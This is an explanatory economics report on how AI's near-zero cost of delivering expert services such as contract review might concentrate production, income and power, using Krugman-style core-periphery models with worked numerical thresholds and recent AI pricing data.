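# Falling costs of delivering cognitive services and the concentration of economic and political power

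## What does it cost to deliver expertise, and how far has AI lowered it?

Cognitive services are work that produces information or judgement, such as legal advice, software code, a diagnosis or a translation. The cost of getting a finished service to a distant buyer, the delivery cost, is separate from the cost of doing the work. Delivery cost was high for a long time because the expert or the client had to travel. The telegraph, the telephone and the internet lowered it in turn. AI models can now do much of the work and answer a buyer on another continent in seconds, which brings delivery cost close to zero and also cuts the cost of the work.

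Economists who study where industries locate have known for decades that cheaper delivery does not always spread work evenly and can let one place or firm serve everybody. Whether that happens to expert work, and whether the supplier then gains political as well as commercial power, depends first on what the costs are.

### One contract, three suppliers

When a company needs an opinion on a contract before signing it, someone must already have acquired the legal expertise, someone must apply it to the contract, and the opinion must reach the company.

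| Supplier | Acquiring the expertise | Producing the review | Delivering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local lawyer | Years of study and practice, which every new lawyer goes through again | The lawyer's time | A meeting, a trip across town, rent on an office near clients |
| Remote lawyer | The same, often where fees and living costs are lower | The same time at a lower wage | An e-mail, plus calls to explain the client's business |
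| AI model | One very expensive training run, which all users share | Seconds or minutes of computing | Data over the internet |

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) estimated the cost of the production step. A junior lawyer cost $74 per contract on average, and the fastest AI model did the same job for about 2 cents. The model was also 99.94 percent cheaper than legal process outsourcers, firms that take in routine legal work from other companies, which implies that an outsourcer charged more than $30 per contract. Outsourcing therefore cost roughly half as much as using a junior lawyer, and the model cost less than a thousandth as much as outsourcing.

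Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *Better Bill GPT*, found a similar gap in a narrower job, checking lawyers' invoices. People took 194 to 316 seconds per invoice at a cost of $4.27, while models took as little as 3.6 seconds and cost cents. The best model made the right approval decision 92 percent of the time, against 72 percent for experienced lawyers. The researchers work for Onit, a legal-software company with an interest in that result.

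The $74 pays for a lawyer's time, which includes repaying part of the lawyer's education, while the 2 cents is a developer's price, which may or may not repay the cost of training the model. The 2 cents also leaves out the cost of mistakes. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models the choice between a person and an AI system and adds a charge for risk to both sides, which for AI covers unreliable output, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation. If the company asks a lawyer to check the model's review, and checking takes a quarter of the usual time, the total is about $18.50, nearly all of it for the lawyer's time.

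Partial automation may be the normal case for a while. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that good accuracy is fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so a firm often does best to let the model handle part of a task and keep a person for the rest. For computer vision, where the data are good, they estimate that only about 11 percent of the pay for vision-related tasks is worth automating when each firm pays for its own system. The share rises sharply when one service covers the whole economy, because all the users split the development cost.

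### How an AI answer reaches the buyer

A developer first trains the model, using thousands of chips to process an enormous body of text for weeks or months and adjust the model's parameters until its output is good. The result is a file of numbers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, put the cost of training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which few potential competitors can raise. That cost is still rising by a factor of 3.5 each year, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry.

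Storing the file costs little, and the developer can copy it onto as many servers as it can pay for. When the company uploads its contract, chips in a data centre run the model on the text and compute the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This step, called inference, adds a cost with every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* contrasts this with the cost of training, which is spread across more users as the model's use grows.

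The reply then travels back over the network. If transmission costs ten cents a gigabyte, sending a 5,000-word review, about 30 kilobytes, costs about 0.0003 cents. That is several thousand times less than the 2 cents for the review itself, and too little to be worth billing for.

On Epoch AI's figures, the cost of inference is mostly the cost of chips and buildings, so it should depend on the supply of chips. Its report *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The construction cost, written off over five years, comes to $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the running cost. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That total does not separate inference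 from training.

The training cost per answer falls as sales grow. If a training run costs $500 million, it adds $10 to the cost of each answer when spread over 50 million answers, and one cent when spread over 50 billion. A lawyer cannot spread the cost of an hour's work this way, because that hour can be sold only once.

The developer does not have long to reach those 50 billion answers, though. Zhang and colleagues followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models with little effort. A frontier model's share of revenue there halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly because rivals released newer models. Companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly. Even so, a developer that wants to keep its customers soon has to train a new model, so training is a recurring cost for the firm even though it is paid only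 once per model.

### What has happened to prices

People who say AI is getting cheaper and people who say it is getting more expensive are often both right, because some mean the price of a fixed level of capability, some the price of the newest frontier model, and some the total cost of a finished task.

The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen sharply. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 54 times as fast as the fall in the cost of electricity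 in the century up to 1973.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) describes an extreme case from the same study. OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on a hard science exam in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question, and by mid-2026 the company's GPT-5.6 Luna model did about as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate, the drop over the same months would have been about 40-fold.

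Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, and much faster for high scores than for low ones. For software engineering, they had so few models that the data are consistent with no fall at all. Zhang and colleagues, with data up to October 2026, found a fall of 71 percent a year, or roughly 3.4-fold. The method probably explains much of the difference. Roodman looked for the cheapest model that reaches a score, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to the models people used most, which people also chose for speed, reputation or out of habit.

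Very little of this decline comes from developers cutting the prices of models already on sale. Zhang and colleagues found that developers of closed models, who keep the parameters private, changed list prices in fewer than 5 percent of the months the models were on sale. Prices fall because buyers move to new models that do more per dollar.

The newest frontier model is a different product each time, and its price has not followed the same path. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) collected list prices from 2020 to early 2026 and found that the median fell from about $30 per million tokens at the start of 2023 to under 50 cents, but that prices for flagship, middle and economy models diverged sharply. The most expensive model, OpenAI's o1-pro, was listed at $150 per million input tokens, two and a half times GPT-3's price in June 2020. Buyers have also used much of the improvement to get better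 answers instead of saving money. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average price paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year.

The cost of a finished task depends on both the price of each token and the number of tokens used. Newer models use many tokens to "reason" before they answer, and AI agents, which carry out long jobs in many steps, use far more than a chat does. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell. In their example, if inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the best score costs 10 times more. At one extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on a reasoning test with a high-effort version of o3.

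The cost per task can also rise because the tasks are larger. A model that does a day's programming for $50 costs more per task than one that answers a question for a cent, but much less than a programmer. Still, Gundlach and colleagues worry that if frontier costs keep rising, the best models will go to users with large budgets, while everyone else gets last year's capability for almost nothing.

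### Did the computing shortage of 2026 reverse the fall?

In April 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that delays in building data centres had left the industry short of computing power and that customers should expect to pay more. Anthropic had just stopped subscribers from using OpenClaw, a popular agent tool, on flat-rate plans and begun charging for it by the token.

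Token prices then fell quickly. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, followed two indexes of what buyers pay. The data firm Silicon Data's index dropped 54 percent from a late-May peak of $2.07 per million tokens, to below $1 in October. The index from Ramp, a spend-management company, dropped 48 percent from its February peak of $1.22. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, had reported a 41 percent fall since March, but that figure also came from Ramp's data, so it is an earlier reading of the same trend and not separate evidence. Silicon Data's index weights prices by use, so it falls when buyers switch to cheaper open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run. Ramp's index doesn't capture that switch because it covers only what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents also lower the average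 price of a token, because they reuse stored text at a discount. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also cutting prices and releasing stronger models for less.

The shortage showed up in the rental price of AI chips, which by late November had risen over the year while token prices had fallen (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Suppliers are absorbing part of the difference because OpenAI and Anthropic are in a price war, and prices below cost can go back up when it ends. But part of the fall in token prices should last. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms alone. Epoch AI's figures show that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each chip now yields more.

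*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind, assumes that the computing cost of a fixed job falls by a factor of four each year, excluding the effect of price wars. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The saving could be smaller in practice, according to the paper, because the most useful work may need ever larger models, and because in contests such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use more of it.

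### Concentration and power

Costs like these give a supplier increasing returns, meaning that its average cost falls as its output grows. This usually happens because more buyers share a large fixed cost, as with the training run that costs $10 an answer at small scale and a cent at large scale. Agglomeration is the clustering of firms and workers in one place because each gains from being near the others. Software companies open offices near San Francisco because engineers live there, and engineers move there because the companies are hiring.

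Firm concentration is easy to confuse with regional concentration. Firm concentration is the share of a market that its largest suppliers hold, wherever they are. It is high if two chains sell 90% of a country's cinema tickets, even if every town has a cinema. Regional concentration is the share of an activity, or of the income from it, that a few places hold. It is high if an industry consists of a thousand small watchmakers in one valley.

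Economic power is the ability to set prices and terms, or to withhold supply. Anthropic used this power when it changed the terms for OpenClaw users, though its customers could switch providers. Ramp's economist told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move between AI providers within a month. Political power is the ability to shape the rules that others must follow, or to deny them access to something they depend on. A company that can write the law governing its own industry has political power, and so does a government that can order a supplier to cut off another country's hospitals.

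Expert work now costs almost nothing to deliver, but learning how to produce it costs a great deal. That combination could concentrate production, income and control in a few firms and places, or cheap delivery could let rivals and buyers everywhere spread them more widely.

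## How can cheaper delivery draw production into one region?

When delivery is expensive, firms have to produce near their buyers. Cheaper delivery lets them produce almost anywhere, but they may concentrate in one region rather than spread out to wherever land and labour are cheapest. *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography* (Krugman, 1991) shows how, as delivery gets cheaper, one of two identical regions can end up with all the factories while the other keeps only its farms. Economists call the region with the factories the core and the other the periphery.

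Paul Krugman was writing about manufactured goods, but *Economic Geography and Trade* (Venables, 2019) applies the same reasoning to any activity that doesn't depend on natural resources or serve fixed local assets, including large parts of the service sector.

### Two regions and two sectors

The two regions are East and West. Half the farmers live in each region, and they can't move. Food travels between the regions for free, so farmers earn the same in both. Manufacturing firms and workers can move.

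Each manufacturing firm makes its own variety of product. It needs a fixed number of workers to start production and more for each unit it makes. This gives it increasing returns, so it does better with one plant serving both regions than with a small plant in each.

Three numbers settle where the firms end up:

- μ is the share of their income that people spend on manufactured varieties.
- σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily buyers switch between varieties. If one firm raises its price by 1 percent, it sells about σ percent less.
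- τ is the iceberg cost. τ units must leave the factory for one to arrive, as if the rest had melted on the way, and τ = 1 means free delivery. At τ = 1.7, a buyer in the other region pays 1.7 times the local price. (Krugman's paper uses the inverse, the fraction that arrives.)

σ also determines how strong increasing returns can be. With σ = 5, each firm charges 25 percent more than it costs to make one more unit. New firms enter until nobody makes a profit, so that margin just covers the fixed cost. If σ is higher, margins are thinner and firms can't recover large fixed costs. Workers, finally, move to whichever region offers the wage that buys more.

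### Why firms gather and why they scatter

Suppose half the manufacturers are in each region, and then a few workers and their firms move from West to East.

The newcomers spend their wages in the East. Eastern firms can sell to them without paying for delivery, so the East becomes a better place to sell from, and firms there can afford higher wages. This is the home market effect. The cost of living in the East also falls, because people there buy more varieties from local firms and fewer that carry a delivery charge. Both changes attract more workers. Their spending attracts more firms, whose products lower the cost of living further.

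Competition for local buyers discourages firms from concentrating in one region. More Eastern firms now sell to the same number of Eastern farmers. Firms that stayed in the West have fewer rivals nearby, and the delivery cost protects them from Eastern firms. If this protection is worth enough, the firms that moved go back.

All three effects weaken as τ falls, but the competition effect weakens fastest at first. With σ = 5 and half the firms in each region, people spend 95 percent of their manufacturing budget on local varieties when τ = 2.1, so a firm sells almost everything at home and is badly hurt when a rival opens in its region. When τ = 1.5, they spend 84 percent locally, and a firm gains less by moving away from its rivals. Below some value of τ, the advantages of being near other firms outweigh the benefit of moving away from them.

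### When an even spread breaks down

Krugman found this switch by computing examples. With σ = 4 and μ = 0.3, workers drifted back to an even split when half of each shipment arrived (τ = 2), and piled into one region when three quarters arrived (τ = 1.33). Puga (1996), in *The rise and fall of regional inequalities*, later worked out the exact point. An even spread becomes unstable when τ falls to the level at which

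τ^(σ−1) = (ρ+μ)(1+μ) / ((ρ−μ)(1−μ)), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

With μ = 0.4 and σ = 5, ρ is 0.8. The numerator is 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68 and the denominator is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so τ^4 = 7 and τ is about 1.63. A region that gains a few extra firms loses them again if τ is above this value and attracts more if τ is below it.

The formula doesn't work if μ is at least as large as ρ, because the denominator is then zero or negative. In this case, people spend so much on manufactures, or increasing returns are so strong, that manufacturers cluster however expensive delivery is. Economists call this a black hole and usually assume that μ is smaller than ρ.

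### When a cluster can last

A different calculation shows whether an existing cluster survives. It starts with every manufacturer in the East and one firm considering a move West, with μ = 0.4, σ = 5 and τ = 1.7.

The firm's workers would have to import every variety at 1.7 times the Eastern price. They spend 40 percent of their income on these varieties, so their cost of living would be 1.7^0.4, or about 1.24, times that in the East. The firm would therefore have to pay wages 24 percent higher than in the East, and its prices would also be 24 percent higher.

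The West accounts for 30 percent of all spending on manufactures and the East for the other 70 percent. In the West, the firm would undercut its Eastern rivals, who have to charge for delivery, and would take in 3.6 times as much as each of them. In the East, its product would cost 2.1 times as much as a local one, and it would take in only 5 percent as much as an Eastern firm. Its total revenue would be 1.11 times that of an Eastern firm, but it would need 1.24 times to cover the higher wages in the West, so it stays in the East.

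At τ = 2.1, moving to the West becomes profitable. The firm would have to pay 35 percent more in wages, but it would earn 79 percent more revenue because the delivery cost protects it so well there. It moves, other firms follow, and the cluster breaks up.

Krugman put this comparison into one expression. All manufacturing can stay in one region as long as

τ^(−μσ) × [(1+μ)/2 × τ^(1−σ) + (1−μ)/2 × τ^(σ−1)] ≤ 1.

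The two terms in the brackets are the lone firm's sales in the core and in the periphery, and the factor in front accounts for the higher wages. With μ = 0.4 and σ = 5, the expression equals 1 when τ is about 1.81. So a cluster can last at any delivery cost up to 1.81, but an even spread breaks down only when the cost falls to 1.63.

The same two formulas give very different answers for other sectors.

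| Share of spending on the footloose sector (μ) | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Even spread breaks down below τ = | Cluster can last up to τ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2.30 | 5.00 |

As delivery gets cheaper, a sector that takes a large share of spending clusters early and is then very hard to disperse. A service that takes only 2 percent of spending stays spread out until delivery is nearly free, because its workers are too few to add much to the local market.

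### Why history decides which region wins

*Lecture 3. Core and Periphery*, a set of university lecture notes, compares real wages in the two regions at three values of the delivery cost τ. At 2.1, the only stable outcome is an even spread of firms. At 1.5, the only stable outcomes are clusters in one region or the other. At 1.7, between the thresholds, all three outcomes are stable, so predicting where firms will be requires knowing where they were before as well as the delivery cost.

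Solving the equations for the points in between shows how large a head start a region needs. At τ = 1.7, the East attracts the rest of manufacturing only if it already has about 84 percent; with any less, workers move back until the regions are equal. At 1.65 it needs about 69 percent. Below 1.63 any lead is enough, even a single extra firm. As delivery gets steadily cheaper, the regions stay roughly equal for a long time, and then a tiny difference between them determines which one gets the manufacturing. Krugman pointed out that if the population had been distributed slightly differently at that moment, the regions might have swapped roles. The paper's informal example is the United States in the nineteenth century, when canals and then railways cut the cost of moving goods and factories collected in a few regions.

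Once production has concentrated in one region, returning delivery costs to an earlier level may not disperse it. Suppose τ falls to 1.6, the East takes all the manufacturing, and a new tariff then pushes τ back up to 1.7. Manufacturing split evenly between the regions would have stayed that way at 1.7, but now that it is all in the East, no firm gains by being the first to leave. Firms would start to leave only if τ rose above 1.81, about 11 percent higher than the level at which the cluster formed.

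Production could still shift if enough firms and workers moved together. At τ = 1.7, if a little more than a sixth of them moved West at once, others would gradually follow until the regions were equal. At τ = 1.5, more than half would have to move, and the West would then become the new core. Venables describes this as a first-mover problem, and notes that governments around the world have set up special economic zones to start new clusters, but many have failed. Krugman allowed that workers might move to the smaller region because they expect others to, provided that people can move quickly and care enough about the future.

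A real core has advantages that the model leaves out. Its buildings already exist and its workers are already trained, so, as Venables argues, firms can lose some of their advantage and still find it worth staying. The result is long periods of stability with occasional abrupt changes.

The wide gap between the thresholds depends on Krugman's assumptions. In Puga's version, workers can change jobs but can't move between regions, and a growing industry has to hire them away from local farms at rising wages. Firms may then move to the larger region gradually as τ falls, rather than all at once after one firm moves. Which region gets ahead still depends on history.

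Geography can also favour one region from the start. Barbero and Zofío (2012), in *The multiregional core-periphery model*, compared four-region transport networks ranging from a ring, where every region is equally well placed, to a star, where one region sits at the centre. The more central the best-placed region was, the higher the delivery cost at which firms began to gather there and at which a cluster there could survive. On every network except the ring, a perfectly even spread of firms was impossible.

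With many regions, cheaper delivery usually leads to fewer, larger clusters. *A footloose entrepreneur model in a continuous space* (2025) found that as transport costs fall, patterns with many small clusters become possible first and patterns with a few large ones later. But production doesn't always end up in a single city. *Bifurcation mechanism at a sustain point of a long narrow economy* (2026) models cities along a line. When a large central city can no longer hold all the industry, it keeps most of it and two smaller cities form on either side. In one of the three versions tested, this happens when delivery becomes cheap enough as well as when it becomes expensive enough.

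### What the model leaves out

Krugman called the model "vastly oversimplified" and conceded in *What's New About the New Economic Geography?* (1998) that its technical shortcuts "preclude any claims of generality". Some of the model's omissions make clustering look weaker than it is, and others make it look stronger.

Since Alfred Marshall in the nineteenth century, economists have explained clusters by three advantages: a shared pool of skilled workers, specialised suppliers, and ideas that pass between neighbouring firms. Krugman deliberately left all three out of his model to test whether buying, selling and moving were enough to create a core, and found that they were. In the model, firms in the core and the periphery are equally efficient, but those in the core have better access to customers, and their workers can buy goods more cheaply.

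Firms in large cities seem to be more productive. According to Venables, a city of 5 million people is typically 12 to 26 percent more productive than one of half a million. Much of the difference comes from able people choosing to live in large cities. Estimates that allow for this imply a gain of about 5 to 10 percent from the city itself, with the largest effect in high-tech industries and business services. Venables also says these productivity advantages could keep a cluster together even if trade were perfectly free.

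AI may weaken the advantages of working near experienced colleagues. Goff, who reviews research on how cities scale, argued in 2026 that people once needed contact with such colleagues to learn what they knew, but can now learn much of it from a model. In one study behind this argument, about 5,000 customer-support agents were given an AI assistant. Productivity rose 14 percent overall and 34 percent for novices, but hardly at all for experienced agents, probably because the assistant passed on what the best agents already did. Goff expects discovery to be an exception, since research teams who work in the same place are more likely to make breakthroughs than remote ones. This is a forecast about cities, which Goff proposes to check in 2035.

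The model also has no housing market, so population growth in Krugman's East only lowers the cost of living. According to Goff's figures, the median house in the San Francisco Bay Area cost $1.45 million in May 2026, more than ten times the median household income. High rents drive away some workers and firms that would otherwise join the core.

The model also has no borders. Its workers move as soon as they would be better off, which is roughly how people behave within one country. Puga noted in the 1990s that only about 1 percent of workers in the European Union were working in a member state other than the one where they were born. If workers stay put, wages rise in the core and remain low elsewhere, which gives firms a reason to leave once delivery is cheap enough. Later versions of the model come closer to professional work. The lecture notes *Analytically Solvable Approach* describe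 one in which only skilled workers move, since they are in fact more mobile than unskilled ones.

### Which assumptions suit goods better than expertise

Four of Krugman's assumptions fit factories better than they fit the sale of advice or code by an AI company.

The growth of the core depends on workers living near their factory and shopping nearby. The same is true of a law firm, whose lawyers live and spend in the city where they practise. It is much less true of a data centre, which employs few people once it is running. The income from an AI answer goes to the developer's staff and shareholders and to chip makers, who may all be far from the data centre. A region could therefore have a great deal of AI computing and get very little of the extra demand that makes a core grow. The home market effect would be stronger where the developers live.

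In Krugman's model, firms are small and earn no profit. A thousand manufacturers can gather in one region, each controlling only the price of its own variety, so production can concentrate there without a few firms dominating it. A theory of where firms locate can't predict how many there will be, and the cost of training a frontier model may leave room for only a few suppliers.

**Krugman's model assumes that people always spend the same share, μ, on the sector.** If the price of every variety halves, people buy twice as much. Only μ, σ and τ affect where firms go, so a cheaper production process has no effect on location if it is available in both regions. By this reasoning, cutting the cost of a contract review from $74 to 2 cents would not in itself move lawyers or firms between regions. But a company that pays 2 cents for a review is unlikely to order 3,700 times as many. The share of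 spending could fall, which would make clustering less likely, or rise if people find enough new uses for cheap expertise. *Economic Geography and Structural Change* (2024) lets the share change as the economy grows. In that model, all footloose production can stay in one region only if trade costs are low enough and productivity is high enough, though for some values of σ, high productivity is enough at any trade cost.

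The model assumes that delivery costs a fixed proportion of the price, as if part of each shipment melted like ice on the way. This is reasonable for freight, where a more valuable shipment often costs more to insure and handle. But the cost of sending data depends on the size of the file, not its value. For the 2-cent contract review, transmission alone would make τ about 1.00015, below every threshold in the table.

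Transmission is only part of the cost of distance. Puga's definition of τ includes the information, sales and support that a firm needs to do business far away, and Venables reports that distance reduces trade in services only slightly less than trade in goods. Suppose using a distant supplier costs a buyer $5 more than using a local one, because someone has to check the supplier's security and compliance with local rules. For a single $74 review, τ is then about 1.07. For a single 2-cent review, it is about 251, so cheaper production has made distance matter more. If the buyer checks once and then orders 10,000 of the 2-cent reviews, τ drops to 1.025. Delivery may therefore already be almost free for large customers of AI services but not for small ones.

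## What do the models predict as delivery becomes almost free?

In Krugman's model, a cluster that has formed can last at any delivery cost below the upper threshold, including zero. But the advantage of being in the core shrinks as τ approaches 1 and disappears when delivery is free, so the model gives little reason to expect nearly free delivery to concentrate expert work in one place.

### How the core's advantage rises and falls

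The size of the advantage is the real income that workers would lose by leaving. Suppose again that all the manufacturers are in the East, with μ = 0.4 and σ = 5, and that one firm moves West with its workers. The most it can pay them without making a loss, adjusted for the cost of living in the West, is this fraction of the Eastern real wage:

τ^(−μ) × [(1+μ)/2 × τ^(1−σ) + (1−μ)/2 × τ^(σ−1)]^(1/σ)

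This is the σ-th root of the expression that Krugman used to check whether a cluster can last.

| Delivery cost τ | Cost of living in the West, compared with the East | Wage the firm can pay, compared with the East | Real wage the movers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | +0.4% | −0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1.1 | +3.9% | −1.7% | 5.4% |
| 1.3 | +11.1% | +2.0% | 8.2% |
| 1.5 | +17.6% | +10.6% | 5.9% |
| 1.81 | +27% | +27% | 0 |

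Leaving raises the movers' cost of living, and their firm loses sales in the East but gains some in the West. When τ is close to 1, the lost sales outweigh the gains because the East is the bigger market, so the firm has to pay lower wages as well.

As τ rises, the gains overtake the losses. At τ = 1.5, a firm in the West with the same factory price as its rivals in the East would sell about a fifth as much as each of them in the East and five times as much in the West. As τ rises further, its sales in the East can't fall much more, but its lead in the West keeps growing. By τ = 1.81, the extra revenue covers the higher cost of living, so workers lose nothing by leaving the East.

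When delivery is almost free, workers would lose very little by leaving the core. If transmission is the only delivery cost, τ is 1.00015 for a 2-cent contract review, and a worker who left would lose about 0.01 percent of real income, or $11 a year on a salary of $100,000. If τ is 1.025, the figure for a customer who checks a supplier once and then orders 10,000 reviews, the loss would be 1.7 percent. Venables notes that when delivery is completely free, any split of industry between the regions is an equilibrium.

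Near-zero delivery costs alone are therefore not enough to predict concentration. Almost any other difference between the regions will outweigh an advantage of a fraction of a percent. For example, if crowding lowered real incomes in the East by 5 percent, the cluster could last only while τ was between about 1.09 and 1.55. Below 1.09 it would break up, whereas in Krugman's model, which has no crowding, it would survive.

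Baldwin and Krugman (2002), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, found the same hump in a version of the model where entrepreneurs can move but production workers can't. With μ = 0.4 and σ = 5, their formula gives a much smaller advantage, peaking at about 1.6 percent when τ is near 1.05, because fewer people move and take their spending with them.

In their model of taxation, a government that hosts the core can tax mobile firms more heavily than its neighbours do, because firms will pay something to stay. The extra tax it can charge is largest when delivery costs are middling. When delivery is almost free, the core has to set a lower tax rate than the periphery, because the periphery could otherwise capture the whole industry by undercutting it slightly.

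European data from 1965 to 2000 are roughly consistent with this. Corporate tax revenue as a share of GDP was always higher in the richer core countries than in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. The gap widened until the mid-1980s and then narrowed, mostly because the poorer countries collected more. But this is a crude test, since tax revenue also rises when companies become more profitable.

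### Why a cluster can break up as delivery gets cheaper

In Krugman's model, the core can keep growing without running short of labour or land, because workers keep arriving and housing costs nothing. In several later models, labour or land is scarce in the core, so industry can spread out again when delivery becomes cheap.

Krugman and Venables (1995), in *Globalization and the Inequality of Nations*, modeled two countries, North and South, whose workers can't emigrate. Manufacturers cluster because they buy parts and materials from one another. If these purchases make up half their costs and σ = 5, an even split of manufacturing between the countries breaks down when τ falls below 1.90. If the share is 30 percent, the threshold is 1.42.

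Once industry gathers in the North, firms compete for workers there and wages rise. Real wages in the South fall, because people there have to import most manufactured goods and pay for delivery. As the delivery cost τ keeps falling, being close to suppliers and customers saves a firm less money, while Southern workers remain cheaper. Eventually the lower wages outweigh that saving and firms move South. Wages in the two countries then converge, which benefits the South but may reduce real wages in the North. In one simulation, the North kept all the manufacturing while τ fell from 1.85 to 1.28, and the South gained some only when τ fell further.

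Wages diverge in this model only if people spend more than half their income on manufactures. With a smaller share, the North can host all manufacturing and still have workers left in farming, so its wages don't rise and firms have no reason to leave.

Puga showed how a smaller industry can spread out too. Farms in that model need land as well as workers, so each worker who leaves for a factory makes the remaining farm workers more productive and harder for factories to hire. In a simulation where manufacturers spent 40 percent of their costs on each other's products, an even spread became unstable when τ fell to 1.57, and industry clustered. The cluster stopped being stable at 1.23, and by 1.21 the only stable outcome was an even spread. When Puga let workers migrate, they moved to the core and kept wages down there, and industry stayed clustered however low τ fell.

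This return to the periphery depends on wages being free to differ between regions. Puga suggests that national pay agreements may have prevented it in Italy. Firms in the south had to pay nearly the same wages as northern firms but lacked their suppliers and nearby customers, so better roads mainly exposed them to northern competition. Puga also cites evidence that European industries with large economies of scale were more concentrated near the centre of the European Union early in its integration, and that this concentration fell slightly in the 1980s. But other things also changed in those years, and Krugman and Venables thought that changes in production technology had probably done more than cheaper transport to shift advantage between regions.

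Land can have the same effect even when everybody is free to move. *The Size of Regions* (Helpman, 1995) replaces Krugman's farmers with a fixed stock of housing in each region and gets the opposite result. When delivery is expensive, people crowd into one region to be near the firms despite the high rents, but once it is cheap they can live where housing is affordable and order what they need.

Helpman relied on numerical examples, but Murata and Thisse (2005), in *A simple model of economic geography à la Helpman-Tabuchi*, proved a similar result for cities where workers lose time commuting. Suppose the average worker loses 10 percent of working time if everyone lives in one city and 5 percent if they split between two. With σ = 5, their formulas imply that a single city can last only if τ is above about 1.06. Below that, workers do better in two smaller cities that trade with each other.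 Faster commuting, by contrast, favours the single city.

In the model in *Regional Specialization and Transport Costs* (Tabuchi and Thisse, 2002), where all firms and workers can move and large cities are costly to live in, industries whose products are cheaper to deliver are more dispersed. Software is one of the more clustered industries, although by this reasoning it should be more spread out than furniture, so something other than delivery cost must be keeping software companies together.

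### What can hold a cluster together when delivery is free

Krugman's model leaves out Marshall's advantages of clustering. These don't depend on the cost of delivering the product, so they could hold a cluster together even when delivery is free (τ = 1).

One of those advantages is the exchange of ideas. Thisse (2009) links new ideas to face-to-face communication and argues that people in cities can specialise more than a scattered population can. An AI developer can send its finished model anywhere, but its researchers may still hear about a failed experiment from a former colleague over lunch.

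Specialist labour works in a similar way. Venables points out that a narrow skill is worth mastering only where enough employers want it. An engineer who knows how to keep ten thousand chips running together through a training run has few potential employers in most cities but several in a city with many developers. The engineer and the employers share the value of this skill, so each new specialist makes the city more attractive to firms, and vice versa.

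Finance may matter too, because a developer has to pay for training before it has anything to sell. Money can cross borders easily, but investors often learn which teams are good by meeting them and people who have worked with them. This probably matters most for new companies, since a large developer with a sales record can raise money from investors who have never visited its offices.

The cluster survives if these benefits are worth more than the extra rent and wages, which depends on the firm. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a developer with that budget employs 5,000 people who each cost $200,000 a year more in an expensive cluster than elsewhere. The location adds $1 billion a year in costs, so it pays for itself if it makes the developer's computing 2.5 percent more productive.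 A law firm spends most of its money on lawyers, so if they cost 30 percent more in the cluster, it needs a productivity gain of nearly 30 percent. AI developers may therefore stay in a cluster where high rents drive out law firms.

### The four locations of an AI service

In Krugman's model, production, income and local spending are all in one place. An AI service can separate them. A hospital in Nairobi might use a model built by a San Francisco company and run on chips in a Norwegian data centre, while a pension fund in Toronto receives part of the profit.

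| Location | What mainly determines it | Most relevant theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where people build the model | Researchers, specialist engineers, investors | Marshall's advantages of clustering, against wages and rents |
| Where chips run it | Electricity, land, permits, chip supply, data rules | Costs of resources that can't move |
| Where owners receive the profit | Who holds the shares, and where the company reports its profit | Ownership of capital |
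| Where buyers use it | Where the buyers already are, and what it costs them to trust a distant supplier | Delivery cost |

With cheaper delivery, the builders no longer have to be near the hospital. Where they locate then depends on the gains from being near other builders, which could keep them together even at τ = 1.

Data centres don't need thousands of researchers nearby, and they can be located where electricity is cheap, as smelters are. If many operators choose the same place, they bid up the price of power and land, just as residents bid up the price of housing in Helpman's model. This favours spreading computing over several regions, as does demand from buyers who want their data kept in their own country.

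Hosting data centres may bring in little income. Running costs, including electricity and staff, are only about a tenth of a data centre's annual cost. Much of the rest pays for chips, which few countries make.

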